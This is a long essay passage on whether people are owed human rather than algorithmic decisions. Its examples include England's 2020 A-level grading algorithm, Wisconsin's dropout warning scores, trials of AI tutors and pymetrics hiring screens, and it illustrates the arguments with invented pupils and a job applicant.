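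Tasioulas adds that people who no longer decide cases become less able to criticise the systems that do. He doubts that discussing hypothetical cases could replace deciding real ones. Susienka thinks the danger extends to citizens in general. She follows John Dewey, who thought that democracies weaken when people feel their contribution makes no difference and lose their sense of responsibility for society. She also argues that applying a law to particular people keeps open the question of whether it is a good law. A teacher who has to tell one young carer after another to repeat the year may start to doubt the school's policy.

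One automated decision about Amina does no harm of this kind, although thousands of such decisions might. The head also gets no useful practice from signing a list. So the argument supports giving people enough real decisions to stay competent, but Amina's need not be among them. Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, with some freedom over which ones. That right fits the argument well, but it wouldn't entitle Amina to a human decision in her own case. If software would decide better, leaving her case to a teacher for practice puts Amina at a disadvantage for the sake of the teacher's training. Hospitals put patients at a similar disadvantage when trainee doctors treat them, but more experienced doctors supervise the trainees.

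Practice doesn't guarantee skill. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as those who did worse. A judge never learns what the defendants she jailed would have done if she had released them, so she can make the same mistake for years. A school that wanted to preserve its teachers' judgement would also have to tell them how their decisions turned out.

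### The case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines four grounds for the right: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand that the state reason properly and consider people individually, and harmful effects on others. He concludes that none justifies the right in general, and thinks limits on automation should instead depend on what the technology can do. In his view, it suits decisions that arise in large numbers and have enough past data, such as welfare claims, hiring, and predictions for bail and sentencing. He considers it unsuited to many of the questions that trials now settle.

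Huq also argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem. Because people design and deploy these systems, he thinks claims to a human decision are about when humans are involved rather than whether they are. Tasioulas then has to explain why later involvement is worth so much more. One answer is that the designers finished their work before Amina had anything to tell them. However, software that reads her explanation can still use it.

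Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. He thinks it would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better. It would have to cover more than statistical calibration, which is a weak requirement by itself. Amina might be able to use such a right to make the school prove that its system works for pupils who have cared for a relative, but she couldn't use it to make a teacher meet with her.

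A right to a human decision can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a school authority's software gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and its teachers would get 130 wrong. If teachers decide every case, 30 more pupils suffer a wrong decision, however respectfully the teachers explain it. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from the community and went back to human choices, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The example doesn't test Susienka's argument, because recognition respect is owed to people and these decisions were about pipes. But it shows that people may reject a more accurate tool even when this harms the households that depend on it.

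Even when humans and software are equally accurate, human decisions can be slow and inconsistent. Tasioulas reports that India's courts have a backlog of some 30 million cases, a figure he takes from Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology who favours judging courts by their results. A claimant who waits years for a hearing gets little benefit from the prospect of a human judge. Tasioulas also cites an American study of asylum applications randomly allocated to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A refused applicant may have had a hearing, a full explanation and a judge who took responsibility, but could still have been admitted by a different judge. Equal treatment also matters for its own sake, so this inconsistency counts against human decisions.

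Critics can also object that these arguments compare software with an ideal judge. Real judges may rationalise decisions they made for other reasons, or give people little chance to speak, as in the bail hearings Angelova and colleagues studied.

### What accuracy leaves undecided

Tasioulas answers the complaint about ideal judges by saying that people can at least hope for honest reasons, real answerability and solidarity from a human, but cannot sensibly hope for them from software. This is a good reason to give judges and teachers more time, but it doesn't help Amina much if the head has 200 names to approve by Friday. The hope is worth some loss of accuracy only if the school gives its staff a realistic chance to fulfil it. Tasioulas accepts that benefits such as consistency might outweigh the values he defends, depending on the kind of decision.

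The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi warn against assuming that machines repair human failings. One of Susienka's examples is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It was more likely to wrongly label black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. The company behind it disputes many of the criticisms, and whether the software is unfair depends largely on how fairness is defined. Collecting more data may not help, because the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to learn it. Evidence that human judges are biased or tired therefore doesn't show that a given program is better, which would require comparing the two on the same kind of case.

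For some decisions, it is also unclear what accuracy would mean. Tasioulas objects that Cass Sunstein, a prominent advocate of algorithms, compares algorithms with bail judges only on how well they predict whether defendants will flee or reoffend. Bail normally also depends on matters such as the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. The objection doesn't apply to the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, who are allowed to consider only those two risks, but it does apply to the decision about whether Amina should repeat the year. Repeating it might give her a firmer grasp of algebra, but it would separate her from her friends and delay her leaving school. Two good teachers could disagree without either being mistaken. Somebody has to decide how much each of these things matters, and Amina may have a better claim to do so than the software or her teachers.

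### Opting out, appealing or banning automation

The three duties that Tasioulas describes would differ in who bears the risk of a wrong decision. If Amina can opt out, she may accept a higher risk of a wrong decision to have a person listen to her. Her choice is hard to object to when she alone bears the risk. But if the decision is about one of the school's ten mentoring places, a teacher's mistake in her favour could leave another pupil without a mentor, and that pupil never agreed to the risk.

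A right to appeal lets pupils who are content with the software's decision keep it, and gives the others someone who can answer for the result. Appeals can make decisions better or worse overall, depending on how often the reversals are right. Some pupils will need help to appeal. Without it, pupils with confident parents will benefit most.

A ban protects pupils who would never dare to opt out or appeal, but it also restricts people who would rather have software decide. Susienka does not want to stop someone from choosing an AI judge, and gives the example of a person who has suffered biased treatment in a country with a history of applying the law unfairly. A pupil whose teachers have assumed the worst of her for years might make the same choice.

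## Decisions about pupils and students

Schools make several kinds of decisions about a pupil, and the reasons for wanting a person to decide vary between them. A mark records what she has shown she can do, and universities and employers may rely on it for years. Offering her extra help depends on a guess about her future. The choice of her next exercise matters little on its own, because a teacher or a program can correct it within minutes.

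### England's A-level algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. These included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which universities use to choose between applicants. Pupils still needed grades, and Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, explains in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) how the exam boards produced them.

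Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting how well each will do. The exam boards then calculated grades for one school and one subject at a time:

1. They started with the grades that the school's pupils had got in that subject in earlier years.
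2. They adjusted these for prior attainment, meaning pupils' results in earlier exams. If this year's class had better earlier results than previous classes, the model predicted more high grades.
3. They gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, so the pupil at the top got the best grade available.
4. Where a school had a small group in a subject (fewer than 15 pupils, looking across this year's entry and the past data), they gave more weight to the teachers' estimates, because no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups.

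In larger groups, the procedure used the teachers' rankings but not their estimated grades. It involved no machine learning, but Williams points out in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that even a simple decision tree drawn by hand is an algorithm.

Leah, an invented pupil, is the best of 20 biology pupils at a school where nobody has recently got an A*, the top grade. Suppose 40% of pupils in the country with earlier results like hers get an A*, while her classmates and the school's former pupils had no realistic chance of one. Her results raise the expected share of A* grades in her class by 40% ÷ 20, or 2 percentage points. Added to the school's past share of zero, that makes the prediction 2%, or 0.4 of a pupil, so in this simplified version of the model nobody in the class gets an A*. Leah gets an A at best, although her teacher ranked her first and estimated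 an A*.

Leah would have got an A* with the same ranking at a school where a tenth of biology pupils usually got one. The adjustment for prior attainment was meant to allow for unusually good pupils, but it applied to the whole class, so Leah's own record made up only a twentieth of it. She would also have done better in a very small group, where her teacher's estimate would have counted. This favoured schools with small classes, including many that charge fees.

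The exam boards lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by a single grade, and 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate. The teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Each estimate might be reasonable, but in a normal year some pupils have a bad day, and the teachers couldn't know which ones.

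Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model predicted more than 90% of pupils' grades to within one grade, after Ofqual removed schools with fewer than 10 entries. Ofqual compares this with the ordinary inconsistency of exam marking. The comparison slightly favours the model, because teachers hadn't ranked their pupils in 2019, so the test couldn't include mistakes in their rankings. A pupil can also lose a university place because of an error of one grade.

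Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments to teachers' estimates were similar in size across socio-economic groups. Among grades of A and A*, the gap between the teachers' estimates and the final grades was larger for better-off pupils, while at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones. The grades could still be seriously unfair to Leah, because these are averages and most pupils from poor families aren't exceptional pupils at schools with weak results.

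In August, after protests, the government abandoned the calculated grades. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. This gave Leah her A*, but it brought back a problem that Ofqual had designed the model to prevent. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so a pupil with a cautious teacher could now get a lower grade than an equally good pupil with a generous one, and universities couldn't tell which kind of teacher a pupil had.

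The episode is therefore weak evidence that people judge pupils better than algorithms do. Leah's teacher was right about her, but teachers as a group were wrong about thousands of others, and nobody could check which estimates were right because the exams never took place. The episode is stronger evidence against using a group's record to decide what one member has achieved. In the *Shonubi* case, the court rejected a sentence based on what other smugglers had carried, and Leah could make the same complaint about a grade based on how former pupils had done in their exams. A risk score may have to rely on other people's records because it predicts the future, but an exam grade normally doesn't have to, because the pupil can sit the exam.

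### Marking by language models

If a language model marked Leah's exam paper, her grade would at least depend on her own answers, but exam boards in England may not use AI as the only marker. According to Tes' *Exams*, the regulator, Ofqual, told them in September 2023 that this breaks its rules, and Ofqual (2024) included the point in its policy on AI. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the relevant rule, which defines an assessor as "a person" who uses criteria to judge what a learner has attained.

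Ofqual's position hasn't softened much. In January 2026, it called AI promising for checking marks and training examiners, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" (Ofqual, 2026). It published an update to its policy in July. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, includes Ofqual's statement that its regulatory approach remains the same.

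Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, has given several reasons why an assessor should be a person. He told MPs in January that AI still makes mistakes and that its marks are hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that he planned to add in a July speech that AI reflects biases and can go beyond the rules people set for it, particularly in cases nobody anticipated.

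The eAA, an industry body for digital assessment, replied to Ofqual's July update that human markers are known to get tired and mark inconsistently, which is why exam boards already use second markers and statistical checks. As with the earlier argument about noise, a list of AI's faults can't show whether AI marks better or worse than people, so the two have to be compared on the same scripts.

A model's rate of agreement with an examiner is hard to interpret without knowing how often examiners agree with each other. If a model gives the same mark as an examiner on 70% of essays, and two experienced examiners also agree on only 70%, the model may be as good as either of them. It may also be worse, since its errors could all fall on one kind of essay while theirs are scattered. A better test would compare the model and a single examiner with a mark that several senior examiners had agreed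 on, and look separately at unusual answers and at groups such as pupils writing in a second language.

Unusual answers are the most serious difficulty. A pupil might solve a physics problem by a valid method that the marking guide doesn't mention, or support an interpretation of a poem that no teacher has suggested. The eAA describes a system that sends responses to a person when its confidence is low. This can catch marking errors when confidence is low, but the system may have high confidence when it marks down an original answer that closely resembles a common mistake. Examiners can make the same error, but a pupil who appeals can ask one to explain why the method doesn't work.

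Examiners rarely meet the pupils whose papers they mark, and exam boards want it that way, because knowing that a pupil had a sick mother or a rude manner might affect her mark. So the argument that only a person can grasp what is particular about another person does little to support human marking of exams. Bauckham's point about challenging marks supports it better. A pupil needs someone who can answer for her grade, and an exam board could provide that through appeals even if software had marked the paper first.

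Bauckham favours the reverse arrangement, in which examiners give the marks and software looks for unexpected patterns, such as an examiner who becomes stricter during the afternoon. Tes reported in 2024 that the exam board AQA planned to trial AI checks on human marking. Software used this way can reduce noise without making the final decision on any pupil. It can do less about mistakes that most examiners share, because it finds errors by looking for marks that differ from the usual pattern.

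Ofqual's rule covers qualifications, not ordinary homework. A teacher marking Amina's first essay after her absence may know how much she has progressed since the last one, and can write comments with that in mind. Knowing the pupil is an advantage here because the purpose is to help her improve, and nobody will use the mark to compare her with strangers.

### Choosing whom to help in Wisconsin

A school has to decide whether to help a pupil before it knows her final results, so it has to predict them. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System until 2023. Perdomo and colleagues investigated whether its scores were accurate, whether its labels led more pupils to graduate, and whether schools needed individual scores at all.

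Researchers compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 pupils in four year groups with whether they graduated on time. If you pick at random one pupil who did and one who didn't, the one who did had the higher score about 80% of the time. Pupils graduated more often than their scores implied, but this doesn't matter much to a school that only uses the scores to rank pupils.

But the scores underestimated some groups' chances of graduating more than others'. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6 both graduated about 80% of the time. Because the scores were closer to the truth for non-white pupils, a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

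The effect of the labels is harder to measure, because pupils labelled high risk differ from other pupils in many ways. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils whose scores were within 0.01 of the point where the label changed. These pupils had almost the same predicted risk, so it was practically a matter of luck which of them got the more serious label. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

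Among the 1,888 pupils near the line between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimated rise was 2.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 7.1. So the labels may have helped a good deal or not at all. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

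These estimates apply only to pupils near the two lines. They provide little information about pupils at very high risk, or about what schools would have done without the system. They also can't show which kinds of help worked. Liu and colleagues point out that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and didn't systematically record what schools did. About two thirds of districts looked at the scores regularly, but schools still needed enough counsellors to act on them.

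Trials of other warning systems have had modest results too. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, in which researchers randomly chose which schools would adopt a system. After a year, the schools that adopted it had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

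A label could also harm pupils if it leads teachers to expect less of them. Kennise Perry, a former pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup, an American news outlet, that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance". She said that having people who cared about her and gave her a second chance had made the difference for her. The estimates show no sign that the high-risk label reduced graduation on average, but they can't rule out a small reduction, and they don't measure how pupils felt about being labelled.

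### Whether schools need individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues then built two new models. One used facts about individual pupils, such as attendance, race and test scores, together with facts about their schools and districts. The other used only the school and district facts, such as the school's size, its average maths score and the district's median income. They trained both on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000.

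Wisconsin labels about 11% of pupils high risk, so the researchers looked at the 11% with the lowest scores in each model. Of the pupils chosen by the model that used facts about individual pupils, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the model that used only school and district, and about 90% statewide. The simpler model therefore identified pupils at high risk almost as well, although it gave every pupil in the same environment the same score.

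It could do this because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same would hold in a place with a very different population, such as New York City.

They argue that the difference between 61% and 68% doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. If a mentor raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, mentoring 100 pupils from either group produces about five more graduates. This assumes that help is equally effective for both groups. Suppose instead that mentoring helps one in eight of the pupils who wouldn't otherwise graduate on time to do so. Of every 100 pupils chosen with individual facts, 39 wouldn't graduate on time without help, so mentoring would add about 4.9 graduates. Of every 100 chosen by school and district,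 32 wouldn't, so it would add 4. Using the individual scores would then produce about one extra graduate for every 100 pupils mentored.

The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. Pupils chosen by school and district had better attendance (91% against 88%) and higher test scores, so they were closer to graduating and might respond better to help. Settling this would require a record of the help each pupil received, which Wisconsin didn't keep.

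School-level targeting also allows help that cannot be allocated using individual scores, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". It also avoids putting a coloured label beside a child's name.

The simpler model's weakness is that it overlooks struggling pupils at successful schools. In the test data, 10% of pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not picked out by the simpler one. If Amina goes to a school where nearly everyone graduates, she would be one of them. Perdomo and colleagues reply that such schools have fewer pupils at risk, so their staff are more likely to have time for her. She would still depend on staff noticing that she is struggling, which is more plausible when a counsellor has five pupils to worry about rather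 than fifty.

For this kind of decision, tailoring predictions more closely to each pupil may achieve less than either side in the dispute assumes. A school could instead offer mentoring to everyone in a year group with high absence, and ask teachers to add pupils they are worried about. Perdomo and colleagues compared two kinds of statistical score with each other, so their study does not show how well teachers would choose pupils.

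### Trials of AI tutors

A tutoring program can adapt an explanation to the mistake a pupil has just made. Several research groups have tested tutors built on language models in randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which kind of teaching.

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where students worked on problems in groups with help from instructors. Half the students started with the AI tutor and half with the class. Scores rose more than twice as much with the AI tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson instead of an hour. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

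The comparison was demanding because group problem-solving usually works better than a lecture. But the instructors had planned the lesson and given the AI tutor step-by-step solutions, so much of the teaching was human work delivered by software. The students took the test right after the lesson, and people admitted to Harvard are unusually good at learning alone.

An ordinary chatbot can instead harm pupils' learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with the standard version scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that they took without the chatbot. The other version used hints written by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Pupils with that version scored 127%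 higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and about the same on the exam.

A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked extremely well. A program that decides what to teach next has the same problem. It moves a pupil on when her answers are correct, so if a chatbot in another window supplied them, the program will move her on before she is ready. The models are old now, and a newer one might explain maths better, but that would do little for a pupil who copies the answer.

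Other trials have kept a human tutor involved. *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The AI drafted each message in an online chat, and an expert tutor could revise it before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only a character or two changed. Pupils then answered 66.2% of new problems on the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% after chats with human tutors alone.

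The researchers call this trial exploratory, and with 165 pupils the difference of 5.5 points is uncertain. The trial also can't show how well the AI would have done unsupervised, because tutors made more than minor changes to almost a quarter of its messages, and a single misleading message might have confused a pupil for the rest of the session. The result does suggest that tutors can spend much less effort on writing without their pupils learning less.

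*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse arrangement, in which the human tutor wrote to the pupil and the AI suggested what to say. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils, pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the suggestions asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away the answer. They also complained that some suggestions didn't suit the pupil's age, which is the kind of error a tutor can correct.

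These trials mainly tested how to explain a topic, not which topic to teach. Teachers, researchers or the platform had largely set the curriculum beforehand. The trials measured pupils' answers to problems, usually soon after the lesson, but not whether pupils still understood the material a year later, chose to continue with the subject or stayed in school. None compared an AI tutor with a teacher who had known the pupil for years, since the human tutors mostly worked through a chat window.

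### Seeing and confirming a pupil

In her book *Caring*, the philosopher of education Nel Noddings argues that a teacher has a moral responsibility to see pupils as they really are and to confirm them as persons. Confirming someone, in her sense, means recognising and encouraging the best that is realistically in them. This requires dialogue, because the teacher has to know the pupil well enough to do it truthfully. In *Machines can't 'personalize' education, only people can*, Maser (2021) uses Noddings's idea to argue against the claim that AI can personalise teaching.

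Suppose Amina comes back to school after looking after her mother and gets her algebra wrong. A tutoring program could find the step she doesn't understand and give her practice on it. Her teacher could do that too, but she could also tell Amina that caring for her mother took determination, and that she expects the same in maths. This praise would also show Amina that someone who knows what happened thinks well of her.

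A language model that knew about the illness could produce the same sentences, and Amina might find them encouraging. But they might not confirm her, because confirmation may require someone who actually holds that opinion of her, as Noddings's description of a teacher who receives the other person suggests. Like Susienka's view of recognition, this view will mainly persuade people who already share the intuition behind it, but pupils may well share it. If Amina values her teacher's praise partly because the teacher doesn't praise everyone, a program that encourages every pupil can't easily replace it.

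The trials of AI tutors count against the claim that pupils can't learn without a teacher who sees and confirms them, since Harvard's students learned more physics from software at home than from instructors in class. The trials don't test the claim that confirmation affects whether someone like Amina keeps coming to school, because the pupils in them had already turned up. Researchers could test that by following pupils for several years and comparing attendance and graduation where teachers do and don't have regular time to talk with each of them. Even a finding of no effect wouldn't refute Noddings entirely, since she treats confirmation as part of a teacher's moral duty and not just as a way to raise results.

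Maser accepts more technology than his title suggests. He thinks teachers can truly see pupils over a video link, and can validate pupils' interests by directing them to apps and online lessons. On this view, a program may choose a pupil's exercise as long as a person pays attention to the pupil.

Bellomo (2024), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Personalization in the Digital Transformation of Education*, divides the work in a similar way. Extrinsic personalisation adapts things like the pace, place and content of lessons to the pupil. Intrinsic personalisation concerns the pupil's development as a person, including her freedom to direct her own life. Bellomo thinks that technology mainly provides the extrinsic kind. He accepts that software can replace teachers in some respects, but not as examples to their pupils. A history teacher who changes her mind when a pupil finds better evidence shows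 the class what it means to care about the truth, and a program that outputs a correction doesn't obviously do the same.

Software can also harm a pupil's development. Richter (2025), in *The ethical acceptability of personalization via intelligent systems in education*, criticises "smart classrooms" that monitor pupils with cameras or eye-tracking and try to increase their concentration. He argues that these systems treat learning as behavioural conditioning, which leaves no room for pupils to become autonomous. He is more favourable to tools that help a pupil set goals, plan her time and question her own arguments. He distinguishes systems mainly by how they affect a pupil's control over her learning, and a teacher who drills a class without explanation fails by the same standard.

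Richter also discusses a worry that applies to much of ordinary schooling. Pupils may become good at organising their work towards goals that someone else has set without ever learning to set their own. An adaptive program can let Amina choose when to study and how quickly to move on, but its designers have already chosen the goal, mastering algebra. If, after caring for her mother, she is wondering whether to train as a nurse, she needs to discuss what she wants to learn and why. A language model could help with that conversation, though a teacher could also arrange for her to spend a day on a hospital ward.

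Supporters of educational technology often say that automating routine work will give teachers more time for individual pupils, a promise Bellomo also describes. The trials with supervised and assisted tutors make it plausible that teachers would save time, but they don't show how schools would use it. A head teacher could have teachers spend the time talking with pupils like Amina, or could give each teacher a larger class.

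## Decisions about job applicants

Employers usually screen applications, interview the applicants who remain, and then decide who gets an offer. Software can do the work at any of these stages, and what a person could add differs from stage to stage.

Ruth, an invented applicant, ran a market stall for six years and now wants a job in a call centre. She dealt with customers every day, but her CV lists no customer service employer. A recruiter who asked about the stall might decide that she has more relevant experience than most applicants, but her application has to pass the screening first.

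### Screening

The software company pymetrics built a tool that screens job applicants using online games. Applicants play 12 or 16 games, which measure traits such as trust, willingness to take risks and how quickly someone processes information. For each job, the employer picks at least 50 people who already do it, and pymetrics trains a model to tell their results apart from those of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5.

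The games have nothing to do with Ruth's work history, so she gets no credit for her stall and the gap on her CV can't hurt her, though it might if a recruiter skimmed the page for familiar company names.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the company's records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers couldn't see what employers did next, but they think a recruiter was unlikely to consider these applicants further. The average position drew 2,404 applications. At three minutes each, a recruiter would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, to read them all.

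Employers influence this kind of screening by choosing the staff whose results the model should look for in applicants. If a call centre picks its 50 longest-serving staff and they are cautious, the model will favour cautious applicants, whether or not caution makes people better at the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the models picked good workers.

They could measure how the models treated different racial groups. Under American guidelines, a hiring procedure may face investigation if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so pymetrics seemed to meet the standard, as its own researchers had reported.

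But the guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues examined one position at a time, 10.6% of positions fell short of the guidelines for Black applicants, and about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and about 15%. An overall average can hide such differences. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal overall pass rates for both sexes. The disparities arose even though the games contain no obvious information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

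Falling below four-fifths isn't proof of unlawful discrimination, and only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The study also doesn't compare the models with recruiters, who might have done worse. Still, it suggests that people could have a useful role at this stage without reading 2,404 applications. An auditor who compared pass rates for each job would notice a pattern that a recruiter looking at one rejected applicant at a time would probably never see.

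### One tool used by many employers

As Cen and Raghavan pointed out, a popular hiring program can repeat the same mistake about Ruth at every company that uses it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to shutting people out everywhere for the same poor reason, even if those people don't share a trait that discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. An algorithm might underrate everyone who hesitates in a particular game.

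The pymetrics records allow a partial test because they cover the same people's applications to different employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, with 41.8% of applicants rejected for each position, the share would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for some positions being harder to get than others and still found more people with no recommendation at all than independent decisions would produce. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

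One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for the next 330 days. If Ruth had played the games with a fever, her results could have counted against her for most of a year at every employer that used the tool.

However, the comparison with independent decisions exaggerates the shared supplier's effect. Some applicants are weaker than others, and ten recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues support their comparison with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. In that study, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, so employers had few weak candidates to agree on. Bommasani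 and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the quality of real applicants.

They also ran 939 people's game results through 495 of the models, as if each person had applied for everything. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had applied for. Under that assumption, someone would need to apply for about 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Most people in the records applied for only one. A recommendation only gets Ruth into the group of applicants that a recruiter might consider.

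The philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people. They point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that it doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose three people apply to two firms that have one job each. If both firms use the same ranking, the first firm hires the person at the top, and the second hires the runner-up. If each firm has its own ranking, the firms may hire a different pair, but one person still ends up without a job. If we know nothing about the rankings, each applicant's chance of being that person is one in three either way.

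This is a good reply to anyone who blames a shared algorithm for unemployment in general. It is less convincing about how unemployment is spread over time, because the example has only one round of hiring. If the three people competed again every month for temporary jobs, one fixed ranking would leave the same person out of work every month, while varied rankings would make them more likely to take turns. The number of people out of work would be the same, but a year without work usually harms someone more than four separate months do. Creel and Hellman's argument is strongest when it concerns the repeated exclusion of the same person.

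In later work, Creel proposes that employers add some randomness to their screening. Doing that, or letting applicants replay the games sooner, would give Ruth some of the variety that recruiters' disagreements provide, so employers don't need human screeners for it. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because one ranking explains the outcomes.

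### What interviews predict

If Ruth gets an interview, she can finally talk about her stall. The interviewer must learn something relevant and give it the right weight alongside her test scores and work history. People may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

Nathan Kuncel and colleagues' 2013 meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies in which either an expert or a formula combined information about the same people. The formulas' predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with how people later performed, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions, even though the experts often knew the job and the organisation. The formulas therefore explained about 19% of the variance in performance, and the experts about 8%.

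A formula can include an interviewer's opinion, like the doctors' opinions that Alur and colleagues used. The call centre could have an interviewer talk to Ruth, rate her experience with customers from 1 to 5, and enter the rating with her test results. The interviewer would find out about Ruth's stall, and the formula would prevent an interviewer who loves markets from giving it too much weight.

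This works only if the interview produces something useful to enter. Many interviews are unstructured, with no fixed questions and no fixed way to assess the answers. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2024) reviews evidence that these interviews predict poorly. Interviewers focus on a few pieces of information and look for confirmation of what they already believe. They also become more confident as they hear more, even if it's irrelevant. Few learn how the people they rejected would have done.

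Researchers followed 24 people whom Yale's medical school had accepted after an interview but who went elsewhere, and 27 people who attended those same schools after Yale had rejected them. They found no statistically significant relationship between Yale's decisions and how the students performed, though with so few students, the study could have missed a moderate difference. A large study from 1947 provides stronger evidence against interviews, because predictions that used both test scores and interviews were 30% worse than predictions from test scores alone. Interviews can make predictions worse if they lead people to pay less attention to better information.

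Human judgement of job applicants has a poor but not hopeless record. Bhargava and Assadi cite an estimate that decisions based on interviews account for at most 10% of the variation in job performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions, work better. But interviewers may drift from the script or chat with applicants before the interview officially starts, and the script depends on its writer's ideas about the job, which may be mistaken.

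### Interviews by an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large experiment in the Philippines in which an AI asked applicants questions and a person weighed the answers. This is close to the opposite of the arrangement just described, where a formula weighs the answers to a person's questions. Jabarian and Henkel ran the experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff for large American and European firms.

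The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. Chance decided what happened to each:

| Interviewer | Applications |
|---|---|
| AI voice agent | 40,103 |
| Human recruiter | 13,557 |
| Applicant's choice | 13,396 |

Human recruiters and the AI followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. At the start of the call, the AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

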